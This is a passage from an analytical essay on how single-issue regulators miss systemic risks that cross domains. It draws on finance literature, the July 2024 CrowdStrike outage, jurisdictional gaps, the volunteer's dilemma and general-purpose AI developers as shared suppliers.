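# Governing systemic risk that crosses the boundaries between single-issue regulators

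## Systemic risk and the division of work among regulators

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system will stop working, not just one of its parts. The term comes from finance, where economists use it to mean the danger that trouble at one bank or in one market will spread until households and companies can no longer borrow. Other systems, such as power grids and computer networks, can also fail as a whole. These systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to another.

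Governments mostly divide the work of preventing such failures by subject. One agency supervises banks, another licenses medicines, and others oversee electricity or privacy. Each is a single-issue agency, meaning that its law gives it one subject or one goal. The goals and powers in that law are its mandate. A bank supervisor can examine a bank's loans and order it to hold more capital, but it normally has no authority to inspect the power station that keeps the bank's computers running. Cross-domain systemic risk is systemic risk whose causes or effects lie in fields that different regulators oversee, so no single mandate covers all of it.

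After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States, the European Union and others set up financial-stability councils, standing bodies in which financial authorities jointly monitor the entire financial system. The EU's is the European Systemic Risk Board. It is an open question whether something similar would work for artificial intelligence (AI), and answering it requires some care with terms, starting with "systemic risk".

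### Three definitions of systemic risk

In *What Is Systemic Risk*, Kaufman and Scott (2003) define systemic risk as the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". They identify it by most or all of the parts moving together, as when banks fail in clusters or many securities lose value at once. The definition is useful mainly because it excludes isolated failures. One bank's collapse, however large and damaging, is not systemic if the other banks carry on. The definition does not specify how trouble spreads, but Kaufman and Scott found three explanations in the literature: a large shock hits all firms, one failure directly causes the next, or a loss at one firm makes investors withdraw money from others that look similar.

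*Systemic Risk* (Schwarcz, 2008) defines systemic risk as the risk that a shock, such as the failure of a market or a firm, sets off a chain of further failures or of large losses to financial institutions, making capital more expensive or harder to get. A string of losses among investors would not qualify on its own, because the definition locates the harm outside the chain, with the companies that can no longer raise money.

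Schwarcz also concluded that a firm's legal category is a poor guide to its importance for the financial system. His example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund (a private, lightly regulated investment fund) that lost hundreds of millions of dollars in August 1998 after Russia defaulted on its bonds. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, feared that the fund's trading partners would all rush to close their contracts and that some credit markets would stop working for days, so it brokered a settlement of the fund's debts. The danger came from the size of the fund's dealings with other firms, and a regulator that looked only at licensed banks could easily have missed it.

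Kaufman and Scott concluded that failing US banks had rarely if ever set off such chains among solvent banks. They looked back at the 1984 failure of Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest US bank, to which nearly 2,300 other banks had lent money or entrusted deposits. No chain started, because the federal deposit insurer protected every creditor. Congressional staff estimated that, without that protection, 27 other banks would have become insolvent at a loss of 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual figure, and none at a loss of ten cents. Kaufman and Scott wrote five years before the 2008 crisis, so their conclusion is hardly final, but their point about method still holds that how common systemic risk looks depends on how it is defined.

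The third formulation is a legal definition, in Article 2(c) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which established the European Systemic Risk Board. It covers any "risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously damage both the real economy (the part that produces goods and services) of the Union or of a member state and the working of the internal market. The current wording dates from 2019. "Disruption" is a lower threshold than "breakdown", and damage to the wider economy is part of the test. The article adds that all types of financial intermediary, market and infrastructure may matter to the system "to some degree", which is close to Schwarcz's point about legal categories.

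Still, Article 2(c) covers only disruption in the financial system, so a blackout or a faulty piece of software counts only once it disrupts finance. Kaufman and Scott's wording best suits risks that cross domains, because the "system" in it can be anything. To work out what such a general concept would contain, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, compared definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. They found four recurring features: large scale, harm to a collective beyond the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and interactions too complex to predict in full. (They credit Schwarcz with a well-known line about cumulative losses along a chain of institutions, but the line is Kaufman's, and Schwarcz quoted it as one of several definitions he found inconsistent.) The EU's AI Act has its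 own definition, which centres on the most advanced models.

### Why governments build narrow agencies

Governments have good reasons to divide work among regulators, even though risks can cross the boundaries between them. Anyone who proposes broader oversight has to address those reasons.

One reason to keep a regulator's mission narrow is expertise. Tirole (2023) wrote *Socially Responsible Agencies* when many people were urging central banks to fight climate change and competition authorities to pursue wider social aims. He drew on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose 1989 book *Bureaucracy* starts from the observation that officials have weak financial incentives and that outsiders struggle to measure their work. Wilson's remedy was a clear mission with a few critical tasks, which creates a shared culture and makes it easier to hire specialists. A central bank with a climate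 mission would need people who can check companies' emissions claims, and Tirole doubted that central banks had that capability.

A narrow goal also makes it easier for outsiders to judge an agency. Voters and legislators can see whether a central bank has kept inflation down. If the bank has five goals, its managers can excuse a failure on one by pointing to their efforts on another. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) formally models officials who care about their careers. In the model, having multiple missions weakens the officials' incentives, especially when outsiders cannot tell which mission they are pursuing. Giving one goal to many agencies creates a similar problem. As Tirole put it, "All being accountable may mean that no-one is", and that objection applies to any scheme for shared oversight of systemic risk.

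Giving a regulator a single issue also protects its goal from competing ones. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) explains how competing goals can cause harm. Suppose an agency has two goals, and effort on one makes the other harder to reach. If its overseers in Congress reward results but can measure them for only one goal, officials will put their effort into that goal and the other will suffer. This can happen without corruption, even when officials want exactly what Congress wants. Biber's examples of conflicting goals include the US Food and Drug Administration, which must keep unsafe drugs off the market and also get good ones to patients quickly, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which must both encourage air travel and keep it safe.

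*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) traces how governments have repeatedly acted on this reasoning after a scare or a disaster. Congress broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 2010, about a month after the Gulf of Mexico oil spill began, the Interior Department started dismantling its offshore drilling regulator, which also sold leases to oil companies and collected revenue from them. The next year, after the Fukushima meltdown, Japan's government moved to take its nuclear regulator out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

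Carrigan then tested the belief behind these reforms against data on 144 US federal agencies, using scores out of 100 that the White House budget office had given them for meeting programme goals. Agencies that combined regulation with other functions averaged 47.9, and the rest averaged 56.9. The gap persisted after he controlled for funding and political leaning. This is decent evidence, but it supports only a limited case for specialisation. Only 11 of the agencies in the higher-scoring group were pure regulators. More importantly, the comparison concerns regulators that also do something else, such as selling leases, and does not show how a regulator covering several subjects would perform. Carrigan concluded that combining functions can still be better than splitting them, for instance when the tasks need close coordination.

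Even advocates of focused agencies accept that focus has limits. As Biber pointed out, every US federal agency has secondary duties, from environmental review to cutting paperwork, so "single-issue" is always a matter of degree. Tirole accepted that unforeseen events can justify an agency going beyond its mission, as central banks did in recent crises. He also noted that agencies with opposed missions need a referee, such as a prime minister who decides between two ministries. But a referee can settle only the disputes that someone brings, so a risk outside every agency's mission may never be considered.

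### The soundness of one firm and the stability of the system

Regulators who take a narrow view can miss a systemic danger even within a single sector. Financial regulators, for example, distinguish microprudential oversight, which aims at the soundness of individual firms, from macroprudential oversight, which aims at the stability of the whole financial system.

Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, rejected the purely microprudential view that a financial system is sound if and only if each institution in it is sound. He argued that some firms can fail with little harm to the economy, and that the system as a whole can get into trouble even when every firm acts prudently, because what is sensible for one firm may be ruinous when all firms do it.

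For example, suppose ten identical banks each own 100 worth of the same bond and owe 95, leaving each with capital of 5, and their regulator requires capital of at least 5 per cent of assets. If the bonds lose 1 per cent of their value, each bank has assets of 99 and capital of 4, or about 4 per cent, which is below the requirement. Each bank prudently sells bonds worth 19 and uses the money to repay debt. It now has assets of 80 and capital of 4, so its ratio is back to 5 per cent. But together the banks have sold bonds worth 190, and suppose this pushes the price down by another 2 per cent. Even if every bank got the old price for the bonds it sold, those it kept are now worth only 78.4. Its capital is down to 2.4 and its ratio to about 3 per cent, so each bank is weaker than before it sold anything, even though it followed the rule.

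Here the microprudential supervisor wrongly treats the price as independent of what banks do, when the banks' own sales are moving it. A speaker for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, compared microprudential rules to a single speed limit for trucks and cars, whatever the traffic (BIS 2014). Macroprudential rules would be stricter for the firm whose failure would do the most damage, and would change with the state of the system.

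In practice supervisors do some of both, and they sometimes disagree on the mix. Borio recalled a dispute in the United States in the early 1990s, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank supervisor, was tightening its standards on property lending and the Federal Reserve worried about the effect on overall risk. Each agency had a defensible reading of its job. The stakes can be high, since the estimates Borio cited suggest that the output lost in a banking crisis can easily exceed a tenth of a country's annual income.

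Each single-issue agency can keep its own sector in order without seeing how the sectors affect one another within the larger system.

### General-purpose AI and the firms that build it

General-purpose AI means a model that can do many kinds of task and that companies build into many products. It became a legal term through the EU's AI Act of 2024. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, quote the Act's definition, which covers a model "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" that others can integrate into their own systems. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the set changes as models improve. A 2025 California law instead sets a fixed threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.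 An upstream developer is the company that builds a model on which regulated firms rely.

General-purpose AI fits awkwardly with single-issue agencies. A bank, a hospital and a power company may all use the same developer's model. Each answers to its own regulator, but the developer may answer to none of them. Schwab and colleagues stress that developers determine what a model can do when they train it, and that every product built on the model inherits those capabilities. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have some authority over how people use AI but host no frontier developer. Four in five of the responsible public bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Binding duties, where they existed, fell mostly on the firms using a model, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required the developer to evaluate it. The United States and China, where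 companies build most of the leading models, were not in the sample.

Why do capable agencies, each doing its own job, miss risks that cross the boundaries between them? What can a council of regulators do about these risks, judging by the record in finance since 2008? How much of that experience applies to AI, where the companies that create the risks are mostly outside the remit of every regulator who might sit on such a council?

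## How a failure spreads from one domain to another

Systemic risk is cross-domain when the causes or effects of a system's failure fall under different regulators. This definition needs to be tighter before anyone can apply it.

The "system" has to be something specific, such as payments, air travel or emergency calls, because otherwise any bad event will look systemic to someone. "Effects" should include only interruptions to another field's own service, as when a software fault stops a hospital from reading its scans, because almost every large failure costs people in other fields money. The boundary between fields depends partly on how each government arranges its agencies. A failure that passes from gas to electricity crosses a regulatory boundary if two agencies oversee them, but not if one energy regulator covers both.

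### Common exposure, cascade and build-up

In common exposure, many organisations depend on the same supplier, asset or model and so fail together, even if they have no dealings with one another. For example, a hospital and an airline that run the same security software can lose their computer systems in the same minute.

In a cascade, a failure spreads because one part depends on another. *Technology Providers and Financial Stability* (Amromin, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a cyberattack on a company that handled payments for banks. The company took its computers offline for several days, and some of its customers could no longer send money in the usual way over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. Those customers had backup procedures but were slow to use them, so other banks received less money than they expected. The failure spread no further because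 these banks could still make their own payments from reserves or with loans from the market and the Federal Reserve.

Harm can also build up from many acts that are each tolerable on their own. Suppose a river can absorb 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year before its fish die, and separate agencies license the farms, the factories and the sewage works. If each agency allows 40 tonnes, the river receives 120, even though nothing has broken down and nobody has exceeded a permit.

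Common exposure, cascades and build-up need different remedies. A backup helps against common exposure only if it doesn't depend on the same thing as the system it backs up. Reserves at each link can stop a cascade, as they did in the payments case. Preventing build-up requires a limit on the total and somebody with the authority to set it.

### A shared supplier in numbers

Common exposure is the easiest of the three to underestimate, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose that banking, hospitals and air travel each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious outage in any year, and that each has its own regulator. If the chances are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is

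0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008,

or about once in 125,000 years.

Now suppose all three rely on one supplier, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year and takes all three down when it does. To keep each sector's total at 2 per cent, the risk from its other causes must be lower than before. Call this remaining risk *q*. A sector gets through the year only if the supplier holds up and nothing else goes wrong, so

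0.99 × (1 − *q*) = 0.98, which gives *q* ≈ 0.0101.

All three sectors fail if the supplier fails, or if the supplier holds up and each sector fails for its own reasons:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0101³ ≈ 0.010001.

That is about once in 100 years, or some 1,250 times as often as before. Yet each regulator would still correctly report a risk of 2 per cent.

Experience would not correct them quickly either, since each sector still has an outage about once in 50 years. Because the failures now come in clusters, the share of years in which at least one sector fails drops from 5.9 to 4.0 per cent, and someone who counted only those years would conclude that things had improved.

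Even if the supplier fails only once in 1,000 years, a triple failure is still about 126 times as likely as it would be if the sectors failed independently. Fallbacks also greatly reduce the risk. If the supplier's risk is again 1 per cent and each sector has a fallback that works half the time, independently of the others, all three sectors fail together about once in 760 years, which is still about 160 times the independent rate.

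When sectors share a supplier, the chance that they all fail stays at about 1 per cent however many sectors are added. If their risks were independent, each extra sector would divide that chance by 50. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a similar result for groups of AI agents built on one model. Because the agents share the model, the expected losses in bad outcomes cannot fall below a certain level, however large the group grows.

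### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike is a US cybersecurity company whose Falcon software monitors its customers' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update, which crashed Windows computers that installed it.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a small error. A new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type accepted anything in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The company's test cases also accepted anything in that field, so they missed the mismatch. One of the rules the company sent out on 19 July required a specific value there. The software tried to read past the end of its list and, because part of it runs in the kernel (the core of the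 operating system), crashed the whole computer.

The update also went to millions of machines at once. CrowdStrike has since started releasing such updates in stages, first to a few computers and then to wider groups. In *An Outage Strikes* (2025), a published hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security, Representative Eric Swalwell recalled that Symantec, another security firm, had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007 and had then switched to gradual releases.

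Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total. Microsoft attributed the wide effects to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises that run critical services. Cho, Humphreys and colleagues (2024), in *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*, a briefing for the US Congress, report CrowdStrike's own figure of 298 customers among the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. A measure based on the share of all computers would not have shown the danger.

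The effects reached fields with quite different regulators:

- **Air travel.** Five US airlines grounded flights, according to Cho and colleagues. Delta was the slowest to recover and cancelled more than 5,500.
- **Banking.** Customers of some banks could not reach their accounts, and some banks had trouble processing transactions.
- **Emergency services.** The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) describes 911 dispatchers in Phoenix writing down callers' details by hand. In Middletown, Ohio, 911 calls did not get through at all.
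- **Hospitals.** Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34 per cent. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans.

The hospital figures are the best available, but they are indirect. Tully and colleagues scanned hospitals' internet addresses from outside and inferred an outage when systems stopped answering, so they could not tell whether staff had a workaround. They sampled only hospitals that use one brand of records software. The timing is still hard to explain any other way, because one of their two scans recorded 128 failures that day, compared with an average of 6 a day over the previous two weeks.

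The usual estimate of the cost, $5.4 billion, comes from Parametrix (2024). It covers direct losses at Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, with health care ($1.9 billion) and banking ($1.1 billion) losing the most. The figure leaves out smaller firms, public bodies and everyone outside the United States, and Parametrix has an interest in the subject because it sells insurance against such outages. Parametrix expected insurers to cover 10 to 20 per cent of the loss, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CIO Dive reported that the analytics firm CyberCube separately estimated insured losses at $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion. The two estimates do not cover the same firms, but they are of the same order of magnitude.

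The outage is better described as evidence that all these fields shared an exposure, at a scale few people had noticed, than as a systemic failure. It probably doesn't meet the strict test of a whole system breaking down. Telephone networks kept running, and most of the hospital services whose downtime Tully and colleagues could measure were back within six hours. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, found "minimal consumer harm" there. The failure did cascade to some extent. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* records that some affected firms provided services to other regulated firms, which widened the disruption.

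### Who had power over the supplier

No US authority oversaw CrowdStrike on behalf of all the sectors that relied on it. Federal bank regulators came closest to having direct power, because the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets them examine services that outside companies perform for banks. As Amromin and colleagues explain, the law covers the service and not the supplier as a whole, and mainly concerns traditional work such as cheque processing and accounting. The regulators directly supervise only a small subset of the thousands of technology suppliers that banks use. It is unclear whether the law covers security software, and even the broadest reading would not have let bank examiners protect users outside banking, such as hospitals.

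Other agencies had less authority. The regulator of US credit unions, the NCUA (2024), has no authority over credit unions' suppliers and calls this a "growing regulatory blind spot". The Federal Communications Commission can require telephone companies to report outages that affect 911, but according to the Congressional Research Service it has limited authority over the IT suppliers whose products connect to emergency systems. The Department of Transportation opened an investigation into how Delta had treated passengers. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, worked with CrowdStrike and published updates and links to the company's guidance.

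In Europe the relevant laws existed but did not yet apply. Britain's rules for critical suppliers to finance took effect in January 2025 and bind a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The first designations, in July 2026, went to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, but not to CrowdStrike. Oversight covers only the services these companies provide to the financial sector, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, so a hospital that uses the same cloud gets no direct protection from it. The EU's equivalent law also began to apply in January 2025, and its financial authorities designated their first 19 suppliers that November, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

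I would not assume that earlier rules would have caught the problem.

Bank risk teams had generally not classed CrowdStrike as a critical supplier, according to *CrowdStrike outage spurs rethink on ‘critical’ vendors*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. One bank's security chief said that people treat such companies as utilities and never think of them going down. Amromin and colleagues point out that even a small supplier can matter a great deal if many important banks need it to reach one another.

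### Hard cases

In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model. Every airline that flew the plane was exposed to the same faulty flight-control software. The disaster still falls outside the definition, because air travel as a whole continued and the causes lay within aviation, where the US regulator that had certified the plane had both the power and the duty to act. If that regulator did its job badly, as many people concluded, the remedy is to fix one agency.

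Antibiotic resistance is harder to classify because the system doesn't fail on any particular day. Bacteria that survive treatment pass on their resistance, so each use of an antibiotic makes the drugs slightly less effective for everyone. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to patients and farmers give them to animals, often under different regulators, and most individual uses look reasonable. But if enough drugs stop working, routine surgery and cancer treatment become much more dangerous, and at some point it is fair to say that the system has failed. The definition should therefore include slow failures, although the arithmetic above doesn't help with them because a gradual decline has no yearly chance of an outage.

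Some shocks cross domains and are absorbed. The payments cyberattack passed from a technology company to banks and then to other banks, but payments continued. It was not a systemic failure, although it might have become one if the receiving banks had held fewer reserves and the Federal Reserve had not lent. Diversification can also help absorb a shock. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) found that software and IT companies suffered less than other industries, and advised insurers to spread their business across industries that use different suppliers. This works only while those suppliers are independent of each other. Two vendors that rent space from the same cloud company may offer much less protection than a customer expects.

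### What complexity research adds

Tight coupling, a term the sociologist Charles Perrow made familiar in his work on industrial accidents, helps explain why some faults spread and others do not. Parts of a system are tightly coupled when trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. CrowdStrike's update was tightly coupled to its customers' machines. If the update had gone first to 1 per cent of the machines it eventually hit, and someone had noticed the fault in time, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But security companies send updates quickly to keep up with attackers, so a staged release could leave some machines exposed for longer.

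The other idea is feedback, in which the effects of a failure add to its cause. The earlier example of the ten banks stopped after one round of bond sales, with each bank down to assets of 78.4 and capital of 2.4. To get its capital back to 5 per cent of assets, each bank must now sell another 30.4, cutting its assets to 48. Together the banks must sell 304, compared with 190 in the first round.

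Cascades can also have a threshold. Suppose each failure causes *R* further failures on average. If *R* is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) failures in total: 2 if *R* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9, and 100 if it is 0.99. If *R* is above 1, a cascade can keep growing until nothing is left to fail. Nagaraj and Lee find a similar threshold in their model, and its position depends on how the network is divided.

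This model is useful for understanding cascades but much less useful for measuring them. A supervisor who estimates *R* at 0.9, give or take 0.2, cannot tell whether to expect a handful of failures or a general collapse, and even that precision is optimistic for a network that has never failed. Nagaraj and Lee call their own numbers illustrative and say that fitting the model to real data is the central open problem. There is also no agreed unit for measuring tight coupling.

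Much of the basic data is missing too. Amromin and colleagues cite a 2023 US Treasury report that found too little combined data to judge how concentrated the financial sector's use of cloud services was. In health care, Tully and colleagues knew of no organisation that could monitor the availability of hospitals' systems nationwide in near-real time.

Supervisors can map shared suppliers without knowing how likely any of them is to fail. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's financial authorities did this before designating critical technology providers, using registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. But these registers do not show which suppliers hospitals and airlines also use.

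## Why specialised agencies leave such risks unattended

Even a complete register of shared suppliers would not settle who should act on it. An agency with diligent, honest officials may know about a danger and still do nothing, because the law gives it no power to act, because its own sector would bear the cost, or because it expects another agency to step in.

### Gaps in mandates

The simplest explanation for neglect is that the law gives nobody the job. Gersen (2013), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, describes two choices that a legislature makes when it divides a field between agencies. It can cover the whole field or leave part of it out, and it can give each part to one agency or let several share it. That makes four possible schemes:

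| | Agencies cover the whole field | Agencies cover only part of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Each part has one agency | No gap, no overlap | Gap |
| Agencies share some parts | Overlap | Gap and overlap |

Several regulators can cover one part of a field while none covers another. This happened in the CrowdStrike outage and is probably usual for risks that cross sectors. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) calls missing authority "jurisdictional underlap" and notes that scholars had studied it much less than overlap.

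Agencies do not always fill such gaps themselves, even though they have reasons to expand. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials seek things like power and reputation, and that a bigger budget helps with most of them. Gersen suggests that Congress could leave boundaries vague on purpose, so that agencies build up expertise in order to claim the territory, but he reports only mixed evidence of empire-building. Some agencies have instead denied that they had authority. The US Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had none over greenhouse gases until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2007. The Food and Drug Administration said for many years that it had no power over tobacco. When it reversed its position, tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Court held that the original position was correct. The gap therefore remained until Congress supplied the power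 in 2009, although the agency had tried to fill it.

James Q. Wilson, whose *Bureaucracy* made the case for clear missions, also tried to explain why agencies turn down new work. Gersen mentions two likely reasons. A new task can blur an agency's sense of mission, and it creates new opportunities to fail. Volunteering to manage a danger that nobody has yet controlled is especially unattractive.

### Costs in one field, benefits in another

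Even clear mandates with no gaps between them would not ensure that agencies address these risks. Gersen describes a coordination problem in which two agencies, each with undisputed authority in its own field, make decisions that harm the other's field. The same problem arises when an agency declines to prevent a harm that would fall mostly outside its field.

Suppose a backup for the payment system would cost the banking sector 10 and would save banks, hospitals and airlines 6 each in expected losses. The bank regulator compares a cost of 10 with a benefit of 6 and declines to require it. The hospital and aviation regulators would like the backup, but they cannot order banks to build it, and neither would make its own sector pay 10 for a benefit of 6. The backup would save 18 in total, so society is worse off by 8 without it, even though each regulator correctly weighed the costs and benefits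 to its own sector.

If ten sectors each gained 6 from a safeguard, the total gain would be 60, but the bank regulator's calculation would not change because it counts only the gain to banks. Society can therefore lose more from an agency's focus on its own sector when the benefits of a safeguard spread more widely.

The problem may largely disappear where agencies can bargain. If hospitals and airlines each contributed 3, banks would pay only 4 for a benefit of 6, and all three sectors would be better off. But a regulator can seldom tax its own sector to pay for a safeguard in another, and each contributor would prefer the other to pay more.

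A legislature can also require an agency to consider effects outside its field, as US law does for environmental effects. This requirement gives the agency a secondary goal, which officials may neglect for their own reasons.

### Goals that crowd out other goals

Wilson used the term "contextual goals" for the secondary goals that every agency has alongside its main task. Biber explained that officials neglect a goal that conflicts with their main work and is hard for overseers to measure, even if no industry has captured the agency. This happens whenever rewards depend on measured results and Congress cannot be certain what officials want.

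Success at preventing a rare disaster is very hard to measure. Suppose several sectors have a 1 per cent chance each year of failing together, and an agency head's work halves it. Over a five-year term, she would have a 97.5 per cent chance of a clean record, compared with 95.1 per cent for a head who did nothing. An overseer who judges the two by whether a disaster happened can hardly tell them apart, but can immediately see the staff time that prevention takes and the complaints it draws from industry.

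Agencies could try to solve this by finding better measures, such as how quickly firms recover in a drill, but Biber doubted that they would do so reliably. Some goals are technically hard to measure, as with rare animals that hide from the people counting them, and others depend on disputed values. An agency's history and the professional training of its staff also pull it towards familiar work. Congress can push back with hearings or budget cuts, but these take up its time, and it delegated the work to save time.

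This doesn't mean governments should abandon focused agencies. Lee (2019) argued that telling an agency to put its core mission first promotes selective attention, but that having Congress delegate new problems to other agencies has drawbacks too. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* partly attributes the weaker results of agencies with conflicting roles to staff being less sure how their work serves the organisation's goals, but warns that separating the roles can lead to neglected goals or poor coordination. Carrigan concluded that combining roles can still be worthwhile when the tasks need coordination, and *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) derives the same result from a formal model. Cross-domain risk fits that condition rather well, so the case for narrow missions is weaker here than for, say, keeping inflation down.

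### Information held apart

Regulators gather information for their own purposes and often cannot pass it on. US law, for example, treats bank examiners' findings as confidential. Other barriers come from habit, such as databases that cannot exchange records or that list the same company under different names.

Suppose one software company serves 15 per cent of banks, 15 per cent of hospitals and 15 per cent of airlines, and each sector's regulator looks closely only at suppliers with a share of 20 per cent or more. None of them will examine the company closely. Each regulator has followed a reasonable rule, but none has recorded the important fact that the same company supplies all three sectors.

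Sending everything to a central office would help, but perhaps less than hoped. Gersen points out that a central coordinator depends on what the agencies choose to report, and that an agency that prefers a particular outcome has a reason to slant its reports. For example, a bank supervisor that feared losing control over technology suppliers might describe its existing checks as adequate.

Specialised agencies may also leave such risks unattended because they struggle to share information, though the evidence for this is more indirect than for the other explanations. US intelligence agencies offer an analogy, since the September 11 attacks exposed how badly they did this. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes a strategy from 2017, sixteen years after the attacks, for making these agencies' data searchable without relying on each agency's separate systems. It argues that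 this needs both a new culture and new technical architecture. Regulators with less of a common purpose would presumably find sharing information harder.

Some of these barriers exist for good reasons. Firms may be more candid with an examiner who can keep information confidential, and a single list of every sector's critical suppliers would be very useful to an attacker. Better information also does not change incentives. In the payment example, the bank regulator knew all the costs and benefits and still declined.

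### Firms that choose their regulator

A firm can sometimes choose its regulator by changing its legal form or buying a company with a different licence, as the insurer AIG did before the 2008 crisis. A regulator funded by fees from the firms it supervises loses income whenever one leaves, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Risky business then tends to move to wherever supervision is weakest. The stricter agency's figures may improve because it no longer supervises the riskiest firms.

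Firms that can choose their regulator resemble plaintiffs in the English courts. For most of English legal history, several courts had overlapping jurisdiction, judges earned a fee for each case, and plaintiffs chose where to sue. *Klerman on Jurisdictional Competition and the Common Law* (Legal History Blog, 2009) presents the legal scholar Daniel Klerman's argument that this gave judges an incentive to compete for cases, which they did by making the law friendlier to plaintiffs. Defendants could not choose the court, and the people who would suffer from a firm's failure are in much the same position when the firm chooses its regulator.

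The parallel has limits, since a firm may also move to a regulator that understands its business better or decides faster. Most firms outside finance have little choice of regulator; a hospital, for example, cannot choose the aviation regulator as its inspector. Firms' ability to switch regulators probably explains a good deal about financial crises but very little about the CrowdStrike outage.

### Waiting for another agency to act

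Agencies can fail to act even when each has the power, the information and a good enough reason to do so. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this problem the volunteer's dilemma. As *Let George Do It* explains, each player decides whether to take a costly action, and everybody benefits if at least one player takes it.

Suppose several agencies could investigate a shared supplier. Investigating costs an agency 4, and every agency gains 10 if anyone does it. An agency with sole responsibility would investigate, for a net gain of 6. When several agencies share the responsibility, each would rather another investigated, because it would then gain 10 instead of 6.

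Call the benefit *b*, the cost *c* and the number of agencies *n*, and suppose that each agency acts with the same probability *p*. An agency that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. An agency that waits gets *b* only if at least one of the other *n* − 1 agencies acts. In equilibrium, meaning that no agency can do better by changing its behaviour alone, acting and waiting must be worth the same:

*b* − *c* = *b* × [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>]

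Cancelling *b* and dividing by it gives

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> = *c*/*b*, so 1 − *p* = (*c*/*b*)<sup>1/(*n*−1)</sup>.

Nobody acts if all *n* agencies wait, which has the probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = (*c*/*b*)<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup>.

Here *c*/*b* is 0.4. With two agencies, each acts 60 per cent of the time, and nobody acts 0.4² = 16 per cent of the time. With five, each acts only about 20 per cent of the time, and nobody acts 0.4<sup>1.25</sup> ≈ 32 per cent of the time. As more agencies join, the chance that nobody acts approaches 40 per cent. A single agency would always have acted, so in this model adding agencies makes things worse. If the burden of acting, *c*, fell from 4 to 1, the chance that none of five agencies acts would drop from about 32 per cent to less than 6 per cent.

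Groups in laboratory experiments mostly do better than the formula predicts. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports an experiment with 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia, who played once in groups of 3 to about 100. Everyone in a group received 10 euros if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost 5 or 8 euros. At the higher cost, the formula gives a group of 15 only a 21 per cent chance of having a volunteer, but all six such groups had one. Among groups of three, 67 per cent had a volunteer at the lower cost, against a predicted 65 per cent or so, and 41 per cent did at the higher cost, against about 28 per cent. These small groups, a third or more of which had no volunteer, are arguably the better guide to regulators, since the number with a stake in one danger is usually closer to three than to fifteen.

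Kopányi-Peuker also summarises an experiment by Goeree and colleagues, in which groups of 2 to 12 people played twenty times. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer. So there is decent evidence that people hold back when others could act, but much weaker evidence that larger groups are more likely to fail. In another experiment she describes, groups of three had two minutes in which anyone could step forward. About 84 per cent succeeded, most of them at the last moment. Regulators facing a slow danger such as antibiotic resistance do not know when the last moment is.

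Unlike most laboratory subjects, agencies can also talk to one another. The game has other equilibria in which one particular player always acts and the rest wait, and these are likely when there is an obvious lead agency. Sharing the work also helps. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) changes the game so that the cost of volunteering falls as more players volunteer, and finds that extra players can then make action more likely if the cost is low enough. The dilemma is therefore most serious when a new danger has no obvious lead agency and one agency would have to tackle it alone.

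### The case for having many overseers

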